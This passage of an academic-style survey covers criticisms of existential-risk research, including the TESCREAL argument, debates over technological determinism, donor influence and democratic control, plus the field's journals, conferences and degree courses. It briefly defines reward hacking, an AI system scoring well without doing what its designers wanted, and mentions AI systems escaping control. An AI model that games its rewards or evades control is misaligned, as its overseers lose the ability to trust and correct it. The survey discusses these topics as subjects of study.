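The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the charge of wrong values to the companies that build AI. Torres had earlier co-written the history of the field's three waves. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their argument that much of the motive comes from a group of seven ideologies: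 transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that this "bundle" descends from Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the hope that humanity could transcend itself. Later transhumanists hoped to achieve this through technology, and the newer movements shared many members and ambitions with them. Gebru and Torres conclude that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI. They think its members harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while speaking of safety and the benefit of humanity.

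The argument's weakness is that it infers people's present aims partly from the ancestry of their ideas. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were also eugenicists, but that does not make today's statisticians eugenicists. Such a history is a good reason to look for surviving prejudice, but the evidence has to come from what people now believe and do. Globaia, in notes on the article, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies.

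In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the argument, saying that the label is useful for identifying assumptions that opponents share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who started the rationalist community, wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. But both assume that AI will help determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars, just as Republicans and Democrats both accept liberal democracy. However, people who share premises can reach opposite conclusions, and plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

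Brennan also finds little evidence of extreme conduct. Much of what Torres objects to, such as raising money and advising governments, is what every social movement does. But Brennan concedes that people in these communities refuse to follow their arguments to repugnant conclusions, yet have no principled place to stop. The defence is candid, though it relies more on the good sense of the people involved than on their theory.

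Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on ancestry. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task against that task, but nobody can specify in advance everything a general system should do. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with defined uses. This is a serious objection to plans for AGI, and many existential-risk researchers share the worry behind it.

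Researchers can also do technical work on AI safety without sharing the views that inspired it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the subject to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers can test an existing system for reward hacking regardless of what they think about posthumans.

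### Whether technology can be stopped

Cremer and Kemp's main criticisms of method are that researchers start from hazards rather than vulnerabilities, a complaint disaster scholars share, and that they calculate expected values from unknown probabilities. Cremer and Kemp also make a criticism from STS, that researchers assume technology develops along a fixed course that people cannot change. Most STS scholars reject this belief, called technological determinism.

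Cremer and Kemp argue that this belief underlies Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development stops. Many researchers therefore recommend speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, and dismiss bans as unrealistic. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has shown why such fine control would be easier than a ban.

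Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed further research. They also argue that early factory owners chose coal-fired steam engines over more efficient water mills because the engines could run in cities, where desperate people needed work. These cases show that politics and economics influence which technologies people use, but they are weaker evidence that governments would give up a technology with great military value, given that the Soviet Union breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

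Events have also weakened the charge of determinism. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and Yudkowsky called for much stronger measures. Whatever researchers assumed in 2021, some of the field's most prominent members are now trying to stop a technology they consider dangerous.

Cremer and Kemp also warn that the response to a risk can itself be dangerous. If a dangerous technology is inevitable, the only protection left may be to watch everyone who could misuse it. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes this situation, and Cremer and Kemp point out that its box of policy implications mentions worldwide surveillance. Bostrom's scheme also counts giving up technological progress as an existential catastrophe, so people who accept both ideas have to choose between a dangerous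 technology under surveillance and what they define as a catastrophe.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the warning. In the United States, the threat of sudden war led to unprecedented secrecy and gave the president alone the power to launch an attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for each disaster's size and severity. That correlation does not show that the powers caused the deaths, because governments that are already failing may turn to emergency powers.

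But bans carry the same danger. A worldwide moratorium on advanced AI would require inspections and a way to punish violators. Yudkowsky supports a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that broke it, even nuclear powers. Torres criticises him for this but also supports a moratorium, and Brennan asks how Torres would enforce one without the threat of force. Cremer and Kemp are right that researchers should consider the danger of the response, and they should do so for the measures they prefer as well.

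### What the research on AI takes for granted

Bareis and colleagues tested the charge of poor method with a systematic literature review. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 for papers on existential or catastrophic risk and AI, and found 233. After removing duplicates and papers on other subjects, they kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, recording how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it said about the material and political conditions that the future it described would require.

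They found a scattered literature with many bold claims and little support. Authors often defined AI by comparison with people, or made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious. One paper supposed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few considered who owns the computers and data centres, or what companies and governments would have to do before an AI system could escape control.

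That last finding is the most useful, because it identifies a gap. The review is less reliable as a judgement on the whole field because, like Jehn and colleagues' survey, it omits much of the technical research on AI safety. Many safety researchers would also reject the idea that a dangerous system has to be conscious, since a system that pursues the wrong goal can do harm without feeling anything.

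Bareis and colleagues also treat opponents as allies. They write that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and US Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen opposes the delays that people worried about existential risk ask for.

Critics of the field's methods are right to object to expected-value calculations that use invented probabilities, an objection some risk analysts and philosophers share. The critics are less convincing when they object to speculation itself, since anyone who studies an unprecedented event has to speculate.

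### Who gets to decide

Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as people with decision-making powers whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to select. Existential-risk researchers hold such powers only indirectly, but Cremer and Kemp note that a British prime minister had cited Ord and that the UN Secretary-General had used the field's vocabulary. Most of the main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depended on a few very rich donors.

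They propose that citizens' assemblies discuss the field's recommendations and that ordinary people approve them. One argument is that those who would bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it. Another is that a varied group can solve problems better than a uniform group of individually more accurate people, as Lu Hong and Scott Page showed mathematically. Their result holds only under certain conditions, and it is about finding correct answers, so it does not settle disagreements about values.

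One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that future generations cannot vote. Present voters might also give extinction less priority than Cremer and Kemp would like, as Coleman and colleagues' American respondents did. A supporter of democracy can accept that result, but more public control might then reduce spending on the field.

Colleagues' reactions to the draft of *Democratising Risk* became part of the argument. In a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that it was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", and that some reviewers had told them the community welcomed criticism and then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending donors. She added that she did not know whether the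 fear was justified.

The replies were mostly friendlier than this account suggests. William MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to fund detailed criticism of longtermism. Others involved in grant-making said that publishing the paper would not count against anyone, and one person wrote that whoever had predicted otherwise "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", a foundation that had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million.

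The most substantial criticism came from the commenter Rubi, who thought Cremer and Kemp had attacked too many things at once and ignored obvious replies, including the case for developing protective technologies first. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, and that nobody expects the field's standard works to rebut every objection. They were right about the double standard, but a critic who calls a policy's rationale "unclear" should still describe the best case for the policy.

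The episode is good evidence that researchers feared their donors, but much weaker evidence that donors punished critics. Another commenter wrote anonymously for fear that open disagreement would end their chances of a job or grant. Drezner later predicted this kind of caution. A donor's public promise cannot remove that caution while a few donors fund most of the field.

### How a research community sustains itself

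In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and her colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this study an ethnography. The researchers examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

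To show how these activities fit together, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety research in the evenings. Each activity brings in people who support the others. Money speeds up the process, as in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many of the community's projects. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but the community continued.

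This explains how the ideas spread but does not show whether they are true. Economists also have career networks, prizes and favourite publications, and because Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth without comparing it with others, they cannot show that it is unusually closed. Their evidence of its influence is stronger. In her UCLA interview, Ahmed said that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that donors had paid to place journalists in major newsrooms. She worries that readers will mistake a small group's opinion for a consensus.

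Some people close to AI safety accept part of this criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would replace reliance on trust and reputation with documented methods and public research materials, so outsiders could check the community's claims. The subtitle of Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers shed academia's "baggage", and perhaps some of its strengths, by building a separate intellectual world. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors focus unusually heavily on technical problems rather than social ones.

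Of the three charges, the one about who decides has been rebutted least. The replies show that donors were willing to hear criticism, but not that people outside the community had any power over its priorities. A narrow group can be right about a danger, but it has less authority to choose which risks everyone else should accept.

### Engagement without rejection

STS can also help researchers reduce existential risk. Lalitha Sundaram, a CSER researcher, objects in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) to the common view that governments either control science from above or leave it alone. She treats science and society as one "sociotechnical" system and governance as everything that steers it, including training, funding and professional habits. In her account, Bostrom's world government is only one of many options.

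Sundaram's main case is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some of them asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they could meet. As far as anyone knows, the others complied. The conference produced safety guidelines that became the basis for much later regulation. But about 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram uses the case to show that scientists can restrain themselves and that who attends a meeting affects which dangers get discussed.

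She finds a wider range of methods in AI. Another meeting at Asilomar in 2017 produced 23 principles, and in 2020 a leading AI conference began requiring authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. It is much less certain whether such measures can restrain companies in fierce competition.

Political theorists have brought older ideas to the subject. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, Kim Caspar Hecker asked whether the field was as new as its members believed. He found that the field made little use of history or political theory, and that scholars outside it had hardly discussed it. He compared it with the work of the German-born philosophers Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, one of the nuclear realists.

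Hecker argues that existential-risk researchers turn the future into a technical problem of choosing the best path and treat technology as humanity's destiny. Heidegger would have seen even the wish to save the species as part of the drive to master everything, a view that leaves no reason to act. Hecker therefore turns to Arendt and Anders, who shared much of this criticism but still thought people had to prevent nuclear war. They were interested in the gap between what people can do and what they can imagine or understand. For example, a president can order millions of deaths in minutes, though nobody can grasp what that would mean.

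The thesis is better evidence of academic interest than the small audience for its subject might suggest. Hecker had public research funding from Britain and Germany, and one of his examiners was Casper Sylvest, who had helped to revive interest in the nuclear realists. Hecker treated the field as worth a long argument without adopting its framework.

Intellectual historians have traced the origins of concern about extinction. In *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), Thomas Moynihan argues that people imagined the end of the world long before they could imagine extinction. A religious apocalypse completes a story and gives it meaning, whereas extinction leaves nobody to find any meaning. Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, has traced how transhumanists moved from confident expansion to fear of existential threats. Her history shows how much concern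 about extinction owes to a particular political movement, which is compatible with Moynihan's account of it as a discovery.

Heidelberg University's Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies opened in 2021 with a grant from the German federal government and publishes a journal, *Apocalyptica*. Scholars there study how societies have imagined the end of their world and lived through it, so they treat a conquest or plague that destroyed one people's way of life as a central case. The centre shows that a university can use public money to study the end of the world seriously, without adopting Bostrom's definition or relying on the donors who fund existential-risk studies.

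## Special issues, conferences and reference books

Scholars of past and imagined apocalypses have their own journal, *Apocalyptica*. Existential-risk researchers have no equivalent, so they often publish in special issues of established journals. A centre holds a conference, and a guest editor gathers papers from the speakers and other authors. Referees comment on the papers, and the journal's own editor supervises the guest editor. Some of this work later reaches students through edited books.

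### From a Cambridge conference to an issue of *Futures*

CSER held its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, advertised one day each on artificial intelligence, environmental damage and bioengineering. The Templeton World Charity Foundation helped pay for the conference and some of the papers, and the Future of Life Institute gave a supplementary grant for the conference.

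Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science at CSER, edited the resulting 2018 issue of *Futures*. In the introduction, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) thank the referees and the journal's editor-in-chief, Ted Fuller. Donors had paid for the meeting, but the papers still had to pass review at a journal that neither the donors nor CSER ran. CSER still had considerable influence, since Currie wrote one of the papers as well as editing the issue, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote another.

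Besides the introduction, the issue has 14 papers by 32 people. Eight of these authors had clear ties to the field's centres: the six who wrote the Cambridge classification of catastrophes, Currie, and David Denkenberger of ALLFED. About 24, or three quarters, came from outside. This rough count slightly overstates the outside share, because some of the 24 already worked on the subject. John Halstead, for example, had co-written a report on existential risk for the Global Priorities Project the year before.

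A stricter count includes only specialists in other subjects, who wrote seven of the papers and made up 15 of the authors:

- Claire Craig of the Royal Society, on how British officials communicate extreme risks
- Jo Husbands of the US National Academies, on biological research that people could misuse
- Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, on ecosystem collapse
- Michael Crowley, Lijun Shang and Malcolm Dando, on chemical weapons that act on the brain
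- Denis Binder, on criminal prosecutions after disasters
- Donghyun Kim and Seul-Ki Song, on climate resilience in Korean cities
- Christine Aicardi and four colleagues, on ethics in the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme

CSER lists Craig, Husbands and Kareiva among the speakers in 2016, so the conference helped get outsiders published. They engaged with the field to different degrees. Craig observed that politicians worry about failing to act when they should, while scientists worry about reporting a finding that is not robust. Anyone who advises a government about rare disasters can use that point without a theory of existential risk. Kareiva and Carranza addressed existential risk directly and argued that the greatest environmental danger to humanity is our ignorance of how stressed ecosystems behave.

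Aicardi and her colleagues called speculation about general AI, one of the field's main concerns, "somewhat premature" and thought it distracted people from the problems of existing systems. AI has since advanced much faster than that judgement implied, but the paper is good evidence that contributors did not have to agree with their hosts.

In one paper, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan recommended a cross-party group on future generations in the British Parliament, and they launched one in January 2018.

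Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh defended the wide range of topics. They suggested that existential risk could be a framework for judging new technologies and institutions, as well as a subject with its own list of dangers. This breadth makes it easy to invite outsiders, but almost any work on resilience could then count as part of the field.

### Other special issues

*Futures* had already published an issue on the subject. In its *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) cite two predecessors, one in a different futures journal.

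| Journal | Year | Edited or introduced by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World Futures* | 2003 | Seidel | Survival research |
| *Futures* | 2009 | Tonn and MacGregor | Human extinction |
| *Futures* | 2015 | Baum and Tonn | Ways to confront catastrophic threats |
| *Futures* | 2018 | Currie | The future of research on catastrophic and existential risk |
| *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* | 2025 | Singer, Rakić, Ravitsky and Crisp | Existential threats and other disasters |

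For the 2015 issue, Baum and Tonn invited papers from every discipline and say they judged them only on merit and fit with the theme. Even so, Baum wrote or co-wrote three of the ten papers, and Denkenberger co-wrote two. Few people outside the field may have wanted to contribute.

Contributors to the issue disagreed about refuges for a small number of survivors. Nick Beckstead argued that they would probably be poor value, because isolated populations and some shelters already exist, and most catastrophes would either leave plenty of other survivors or kill the people in the refuge too. Baum, Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra thought refuges underground, underwater or in space could be made to work, but did not compare their cost with that of other precautions.

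Philosophers have published an issue of *The Monist* on existential risk, and political scientists a special section of *Global Policy* in memory of Nathan Sears.

The 2025 issue in the table came from a conference in Montenegro in May 2024. The Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade, the Hastings Center and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics organised it, according to Singer, Rakić and colleagues' *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*. All three are ethics centres with much wider interests, so the conference is better evidence of interest from outside the field than one that CSER organised. The journal is weaker evidence, because it is the renamed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published Bostrom's founding paper. The contributors also included Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Center for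 the Study of Bioethics' *Special Issue of JEET*.

### Conferences

The Future of Humanity Institute held an early conference on the whole class of risks in Oxford in 2008, the year the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out. The programme for the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* includes lectures on insurance, social collapse and ecological diversity. Jonathan Wiener gave a lecture called "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" eight years before his article of that name appeared in *Global Policy*. Talks can take that long to reach a journal when no special issue collects them.

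| Year | Place | Organiser | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute | Global catastrophic risks |
| 2016 | Cambridge | CSER | AI, environmental damage and bioengineering |
| 2017 | Los Angeles | Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences | Catastrophic and existential risk |
| 2017 | Gothenburg | University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology | Existential risk to humanity |
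| 2018 | Cambridge | CSER | Developments and difficulties in the field |
| 2020 | Cambridge | CSER | Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*, revisited |
| 2022 | Cambridge | CSER | Future risks, past catastrophes and global responses |
| 2023 | Stanford | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | How risks interact and cascade |
| 2024 | Cambridge | CSER | Systemic risk, history and disaster risk reduction |
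| 2026 | Stanford | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Emerging technologies |
| 2026 (scheduled) | Cambridge | CSER | Governance |

The Cambridge series has moved closer to disaster studies. Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR, who later co-wrote the United Nations briefing note on escalating hazards, spoke in 2022. Mami Mizutori, a former head of UNDRR, gave the 2024 keynote. According to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024*, CSER invited papers for that meeting on how governments could include global catastrophes in their ordinary plans for reducing disaster risk. It also wanted historians to contribute more focused work than the "big history" that researchers in the field had usually relied on. CSER scheduled the next conference for 17 and 18 September 2026 at Magdalene College.

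Dan Zimmer, one of the organisers of Stanford's 2023 conference, says in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* that critics had objected to the field's narrow philosophical and methodological foundations. The organisers therefore sought speakers from disciplines rarely represented at such meetings. Zimmer argued that decisions about what people should sacrifice for survival could not be left to "a small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists", a complaint much like Cremer and Kemp's. Stanford's programme in science, technology and society was one of the sponsors.

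Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards (2023) edited the proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, which contain 19 papers besides the introduction and conclusion. The papers' subjects include psychology, aesthetics and the legitimacy of emergency government. Florian Jehn examined how the limits that scientists recommend for human pressure on the planet would affect survivors of a nuclear war. Using less nitrogen fertiliser today reduces pollution but also leaves less nitrogen in the soil for a nuclear winter, when factories might be unable to make more fertiliser.

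*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) argues that groups which share and process information well would cope better with many kinds of disaster. Vicky Chuqiao Yang, then an assistant professor at MIT's business school, had partial support from the US National Science Foundation. At least one paper in a volume on existential risk therefore had some public funding, though the grant may have been for her wider research on collective intelligence.

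The Stanford initiative published the proceedings itself, and all three editors had helped run the conference. Contributors got a permanent, citable record, but no outside journal had to accept their work. The volume is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance than the *Futures* issue, although it covers at least as wide a range of disciplines.

Stanford's more recent meetings offer fewer opportunities for new authors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's one-day programme for April 2026 consists of invited talks and panels, with a poster session over lunch for other researchers. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former US arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller and the political scientist Scott Sagan. Their presence gives the event prestige, but experts on nuclear weapons can speak at such a meeting without changing what they study or how they study it.

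Jehn and colleagues add that conferences on these risks take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States, which makes it hard for researchers elsewhere to join the field.

### Books for teaching

Edited books give newcomers a manageable reading list. *Global Catastrophic Risks* begins with several chapters on general questions such as bias and probability, then gives most of the major dangers a chapter each. A teacher could assign the chapter on asteroids or pandemics to students with no interest in the rest.

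*The Era of Global Risk* (2023) is subtitled *An Introduction to Existential Risk Studies*, so its editors presented the field as an established subject that students could enter. According to *Afterword* (2023) by SJ Beard, one of the editors, many of its ten chapters grew out of CSER's 2020 conference. The first five cover the field's history, methods, governance, links with injustice, and lack of diversity. The other five discuss natural hazards, environmental damage, biotechnology, AI safety and military AI. Beard prefers to call these "risk drivers", because each contributes to a shared danger through its effects on the others.

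Its contributors include volcanologists, lawyers and economists, as well as NASA's planetary defence officer. But the book came out of a CSER research programme and largely presents that centre's approach. Students who read only this book would learn much more about vulnerability than about the arguments for longtermism. It is free to read online, so it is easy to assign.

*An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), edited by Beard and Tom Hobson, collects important texts, including reprints such as Liu, Lauta and Maas's paper on "boring apocalypses", which first appeared in the 2018 *Futures* issue. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that both recent volumes cover a wider range of methods and ethical views than Ord's *The Precipice* and include criticism of the field.

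*Program Beyond Risk* (2024), the schedule for a May 2024 meeting, is one sign that the route works. Its reading list includes *The Era of Global Risk* and the Cambridge classification from *Futures* alongside a United Nations report on disasters. However, the meeting opened with a conversation with Beard, so the readings were hardly chosen independently.

In a 2025 review in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, a Cambridge University Press journal on the extinction of species in general, Ó hÉigeartaigh examines what could cause human extinction and how likely it is. For comparison, he reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could end humanity, and considers nuclear war unlikely to do so directly.

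The review uses "existential risk" to mean extinction risk and gives the ethical debates only a brief section, so readers who study extinct animals can follow it easily. Its author is prominent in existential-risk studies, but the editors of a journal on extinction evidently thought that human extinction fell within the journal's scope.

### Whether the field needs its own journal

Special issues appear irregularly, so a researcher who finishes a paper between them may have nowhere obvious to send it. Jehn and colleagues argue that work on global catastrophe is hard to find because it is scattered across many outlets. They consider *Futures* the closest thing to a home journal but object to its broad scope, its subscription charges and its commercial publisher, Elsevier. They would prefer a "diamond" open-access journal, which charges neither authors nor readers. Such a journal could also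 help young researchers' careers, since hiring committees usually give more weight to refereed articles than to reports and forum posts.

Jehn and colleagues are cautious about a dedicated journal, both because publishing in other disciplines' journals has advantages and because the field may be too small to support one. A quarterly with 15 papers an issue would need 60 a year, equal to 40% of the roughly 150 documents their search found for 2023. Many of those documents mention the subject only in passing, and many authors would still prefer a journal in their own discipline.

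Isolation is the more serious danger. A food scientist is more likely to notice a paper on microbial protein in a food journal than in a journal about existential risk. Jehn and colleagues suggest remedies that need fewer resources, such as a curated collection on a preprint server and independent services that review papers after they appear online. These would make the work easier to find without isolating it from other disciplines, but they would help less with a young researcher's need for a recognised publication.

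The field had no dedicated journal when Jehn and colleagues published their review in July 2025, and there was no clear sign of one by December 2026. AI alignment researchers have come closer. In *An Alignment Journal*, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal called *Alignment*, with advisers from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Texas, but no first issue seems to have appeared by December 2026.

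Riedel and MacKinlay want to start with theoretical work that needs closer checking than a blog post receives but does not suit machine-learning conferences, where referees tend to reward better scores on standard tests. They plan to pay referees, which few academic journals do. Under one proposed scale, a referee would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing a public guide to the paper. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The organisers tried a simpler version at a 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper.

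Donors would fund the journal, and the organisers say they have enough money for the first year. They admit in a later post about its policies that other academics might see the fees as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". They plan to recruit referees from neighbouring disciplines to avoid isolation, and do not intend to judge papers by their political usefulness. Even if they succeed, the journal would not publish research on volcanoes, famine or the ethics of extinction, and it could draw AI papers away from any general journal started later in the field.

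## University courses and degrees

A degree commits a university to a subject more firmly than a grant or an optional course does. Committees outside the proposing department usually have to approve the degree's syllabus and assessment, and examiners then have to mark the work. One enthusiastic professor can often start an optional course, but it may end when that professor leaves or loses interest.

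### The Cambridge degrees

The University of Cambridge's CSER announced the "world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies" in a 2024 job advert, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2*. The course, a one-year master's degree called the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, took its first students in October 2025.

The field's first full-time degree, at the University of Cambridge, leaves the field's usual name, existential risk, out of its title, and the university's adverts and course descriptions do not explain why. Cambridge now calls the subject "global risk studies" and treats existential risk as one part of it. The university also wants graduates to understand "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices", so the degree includes some criticism of the field's research.

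At the University of Cambridge, students take two core modules totalling 24 hours of seminars, at least four specialist electives of six hours each, and eight hours on methods for studying possible futures. A dissertation of up to 12,000 words counts for half of the final mark, two essays for 40%, and a presentation and a short essay on futures methods for the remaining 10%. Apart from the futures module, this structure would be familiar to a student of history or politics.

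The Cambridge data-science centre C2D3 posted a notice for CSER, *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, that describes the degree's two core modules. One surveys risk and resilience around the world, and the other covers topics such as gender, inequality, health and the environment. The electives cover AI, nuclear security, biosecurity, health protection, disaster risk and policy. The University of Cambridge names geography, science and technology studies, environmental sciences, international relations and philosophy among the contributing disciplines. This list, which is not complete, omits economics. The emphasis on inequality and resilience is much closer to disaster studies than to Parfit's or Bostrom's arguments about future generations.

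CSER has an endowed chair, but the teaching posts it has advertised for the degree are temporary. It had funding for two assistant professors for an initial four years, and for a teaching associate for three years from November 2026. It also looked for supervisors elsewhere in the university. New programmes often start this way, but a degree normally has to continue after its teachers' first contracts end.

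CSER assessed the market before the launch and found no similar course anywhere. That could mean there was unmet demand, or that other universities expected too few students. Enrolment figures would help show which, but Cambridge does not appear to have published any for its 2025 or 2026 intake. Applications for October 2027 opened in September 2026, so the university plans at least one more intake.

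Cambridge has also announced a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, due to start in October 2027. Under the university's published rules, two assessors will review each student's progress after the first year. Two examiners will later read a thesis of up to 80,000 words and question the candidate on it and the wider field. Kim Caspar Hecker wrote a Cambridge thesis on existential risk in 2018, before the field had its own doctorate.

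A doctorate tests the field's standing more than the MPhil does, because it needs enough qualified examiners as well as willing students. Like a dedicated journal, it may also reduce contact between the field's researchers and older disciplines. The University of Cambridge plans to limit this by using supervisors from many subjects.

### A module for lawyers and mathematicians

In October 2026 the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, started a one-semester module called "Existential Risks to Humanity". It carries 10 European credits, about a third of a full-time semester's work. More than 70 people had applied for the 30 places by the start of October, according to *Existenzielle Risiken für die Menschheit* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. The module is free and applying required only a short letter, so the applications are better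 evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay for a degree.

Students from every faculty can apply for a module on existential risk at FernUniversität in Hagen, but not all of them earn credit. The module description, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks to Humanity* (2026), lists degrees in law, mathematics, and business and economics that give credit for it. Master's students in philosophy receive only a certificate unless their faculty agrees to treat the module as a seminar, which is odd, since philosophers founded the subject. The credit in mathematics and economics is the stronger sign of acceptance, because neither subject is the convener's own.

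Marks depend on what students contribute to two simulations. In ParEvo, they spend about half an hour a day for nine days writing a shared story about the world's food supply after Tambora erupts again. In Intelligence Rising, they spend five hours playing governments, companies and international organisations that must respond to advances in AI. Students who fail cannot retake the module.

The convener, Julius Weitzdörfer, is a legal scholar who began working on risk after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. He developed the module with SJ Beard, and both belong to CSER. Florian Jehn, who led the large survey of the field's literature, is one of the lecturers. The course page, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Existential Risks to Humanity (Launch 2026)*, lists 14 works, nine of which Weitzdörfer or Beard wrote, co-wrote or edited. The module is therefore more a case of existential-risk researchers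 bringing their subject to a new university than of German lawyers taking it up independently.

The funding comes from the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which supports university teaching and is not one of the field's usual donors. After a two-year trial, Weitzdörfer's team plans to release the teaching materials openly so that other universities can use them.

### Undergraduate courses at Stanford and Chicago

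Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's programme in science, technology and society, first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019. The teachers had expected 40 students, but almost 100 had enrolled by 2020, according to the Stanford News article *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*. The course counted towards Stanford's general requirements in scientific method and social inquiry.

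Stanford has kept the course and scheduled it for spring 2027 under a new number, with Luby teaching. Students who want to go further can choose a concentration within the STS major. According to Stanford University's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)*, they take at least 12 courses, combining technical work with history or social science. They may study a large earthquake or a genocide as well as a threat to all of humanity. Some of the field's sharpest critics work in science and technology studies, but Stanford accommodated the subject in its programme by broadening it to include these smaller catastrophes.

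The astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans teach "Are We Doomed?" at the University of Chicago. More than 75 undergraduates enrolled when they first offered it, online, in spring 2021, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* reports. They taught it again in 2024 to several dozen undergraduate and graduate students, according to Galchen's *New Yorker* article on the class. Chicago lists the course under astronomy, sociology and its interdisciplinary "Big Problems" programme. Holz chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. The first reading in 2024 was the board's then-latest statement.

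The table compares some of the course material from Edwards and Luby's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020) and Holz and Evans's *Are We Doomed?* (2024).

| Subject | Stanford, 2020 | Chicago, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A timeline of close calls, an article on nuclear winter, a Ray Bradbury story | The Doomsday Clock statement, an article on the effects of nuclear war, *Dr. Strangelove* |
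| Artificial intelligence | Parts of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, an article on autonomous weapons | A paper on managing AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, an article by Stuart Russell |
| Pandemics | Articles on the 1918 influenza and on rebuilding an extinct poxvirus | A graphic history of germ warfare, the film *Contagion* |
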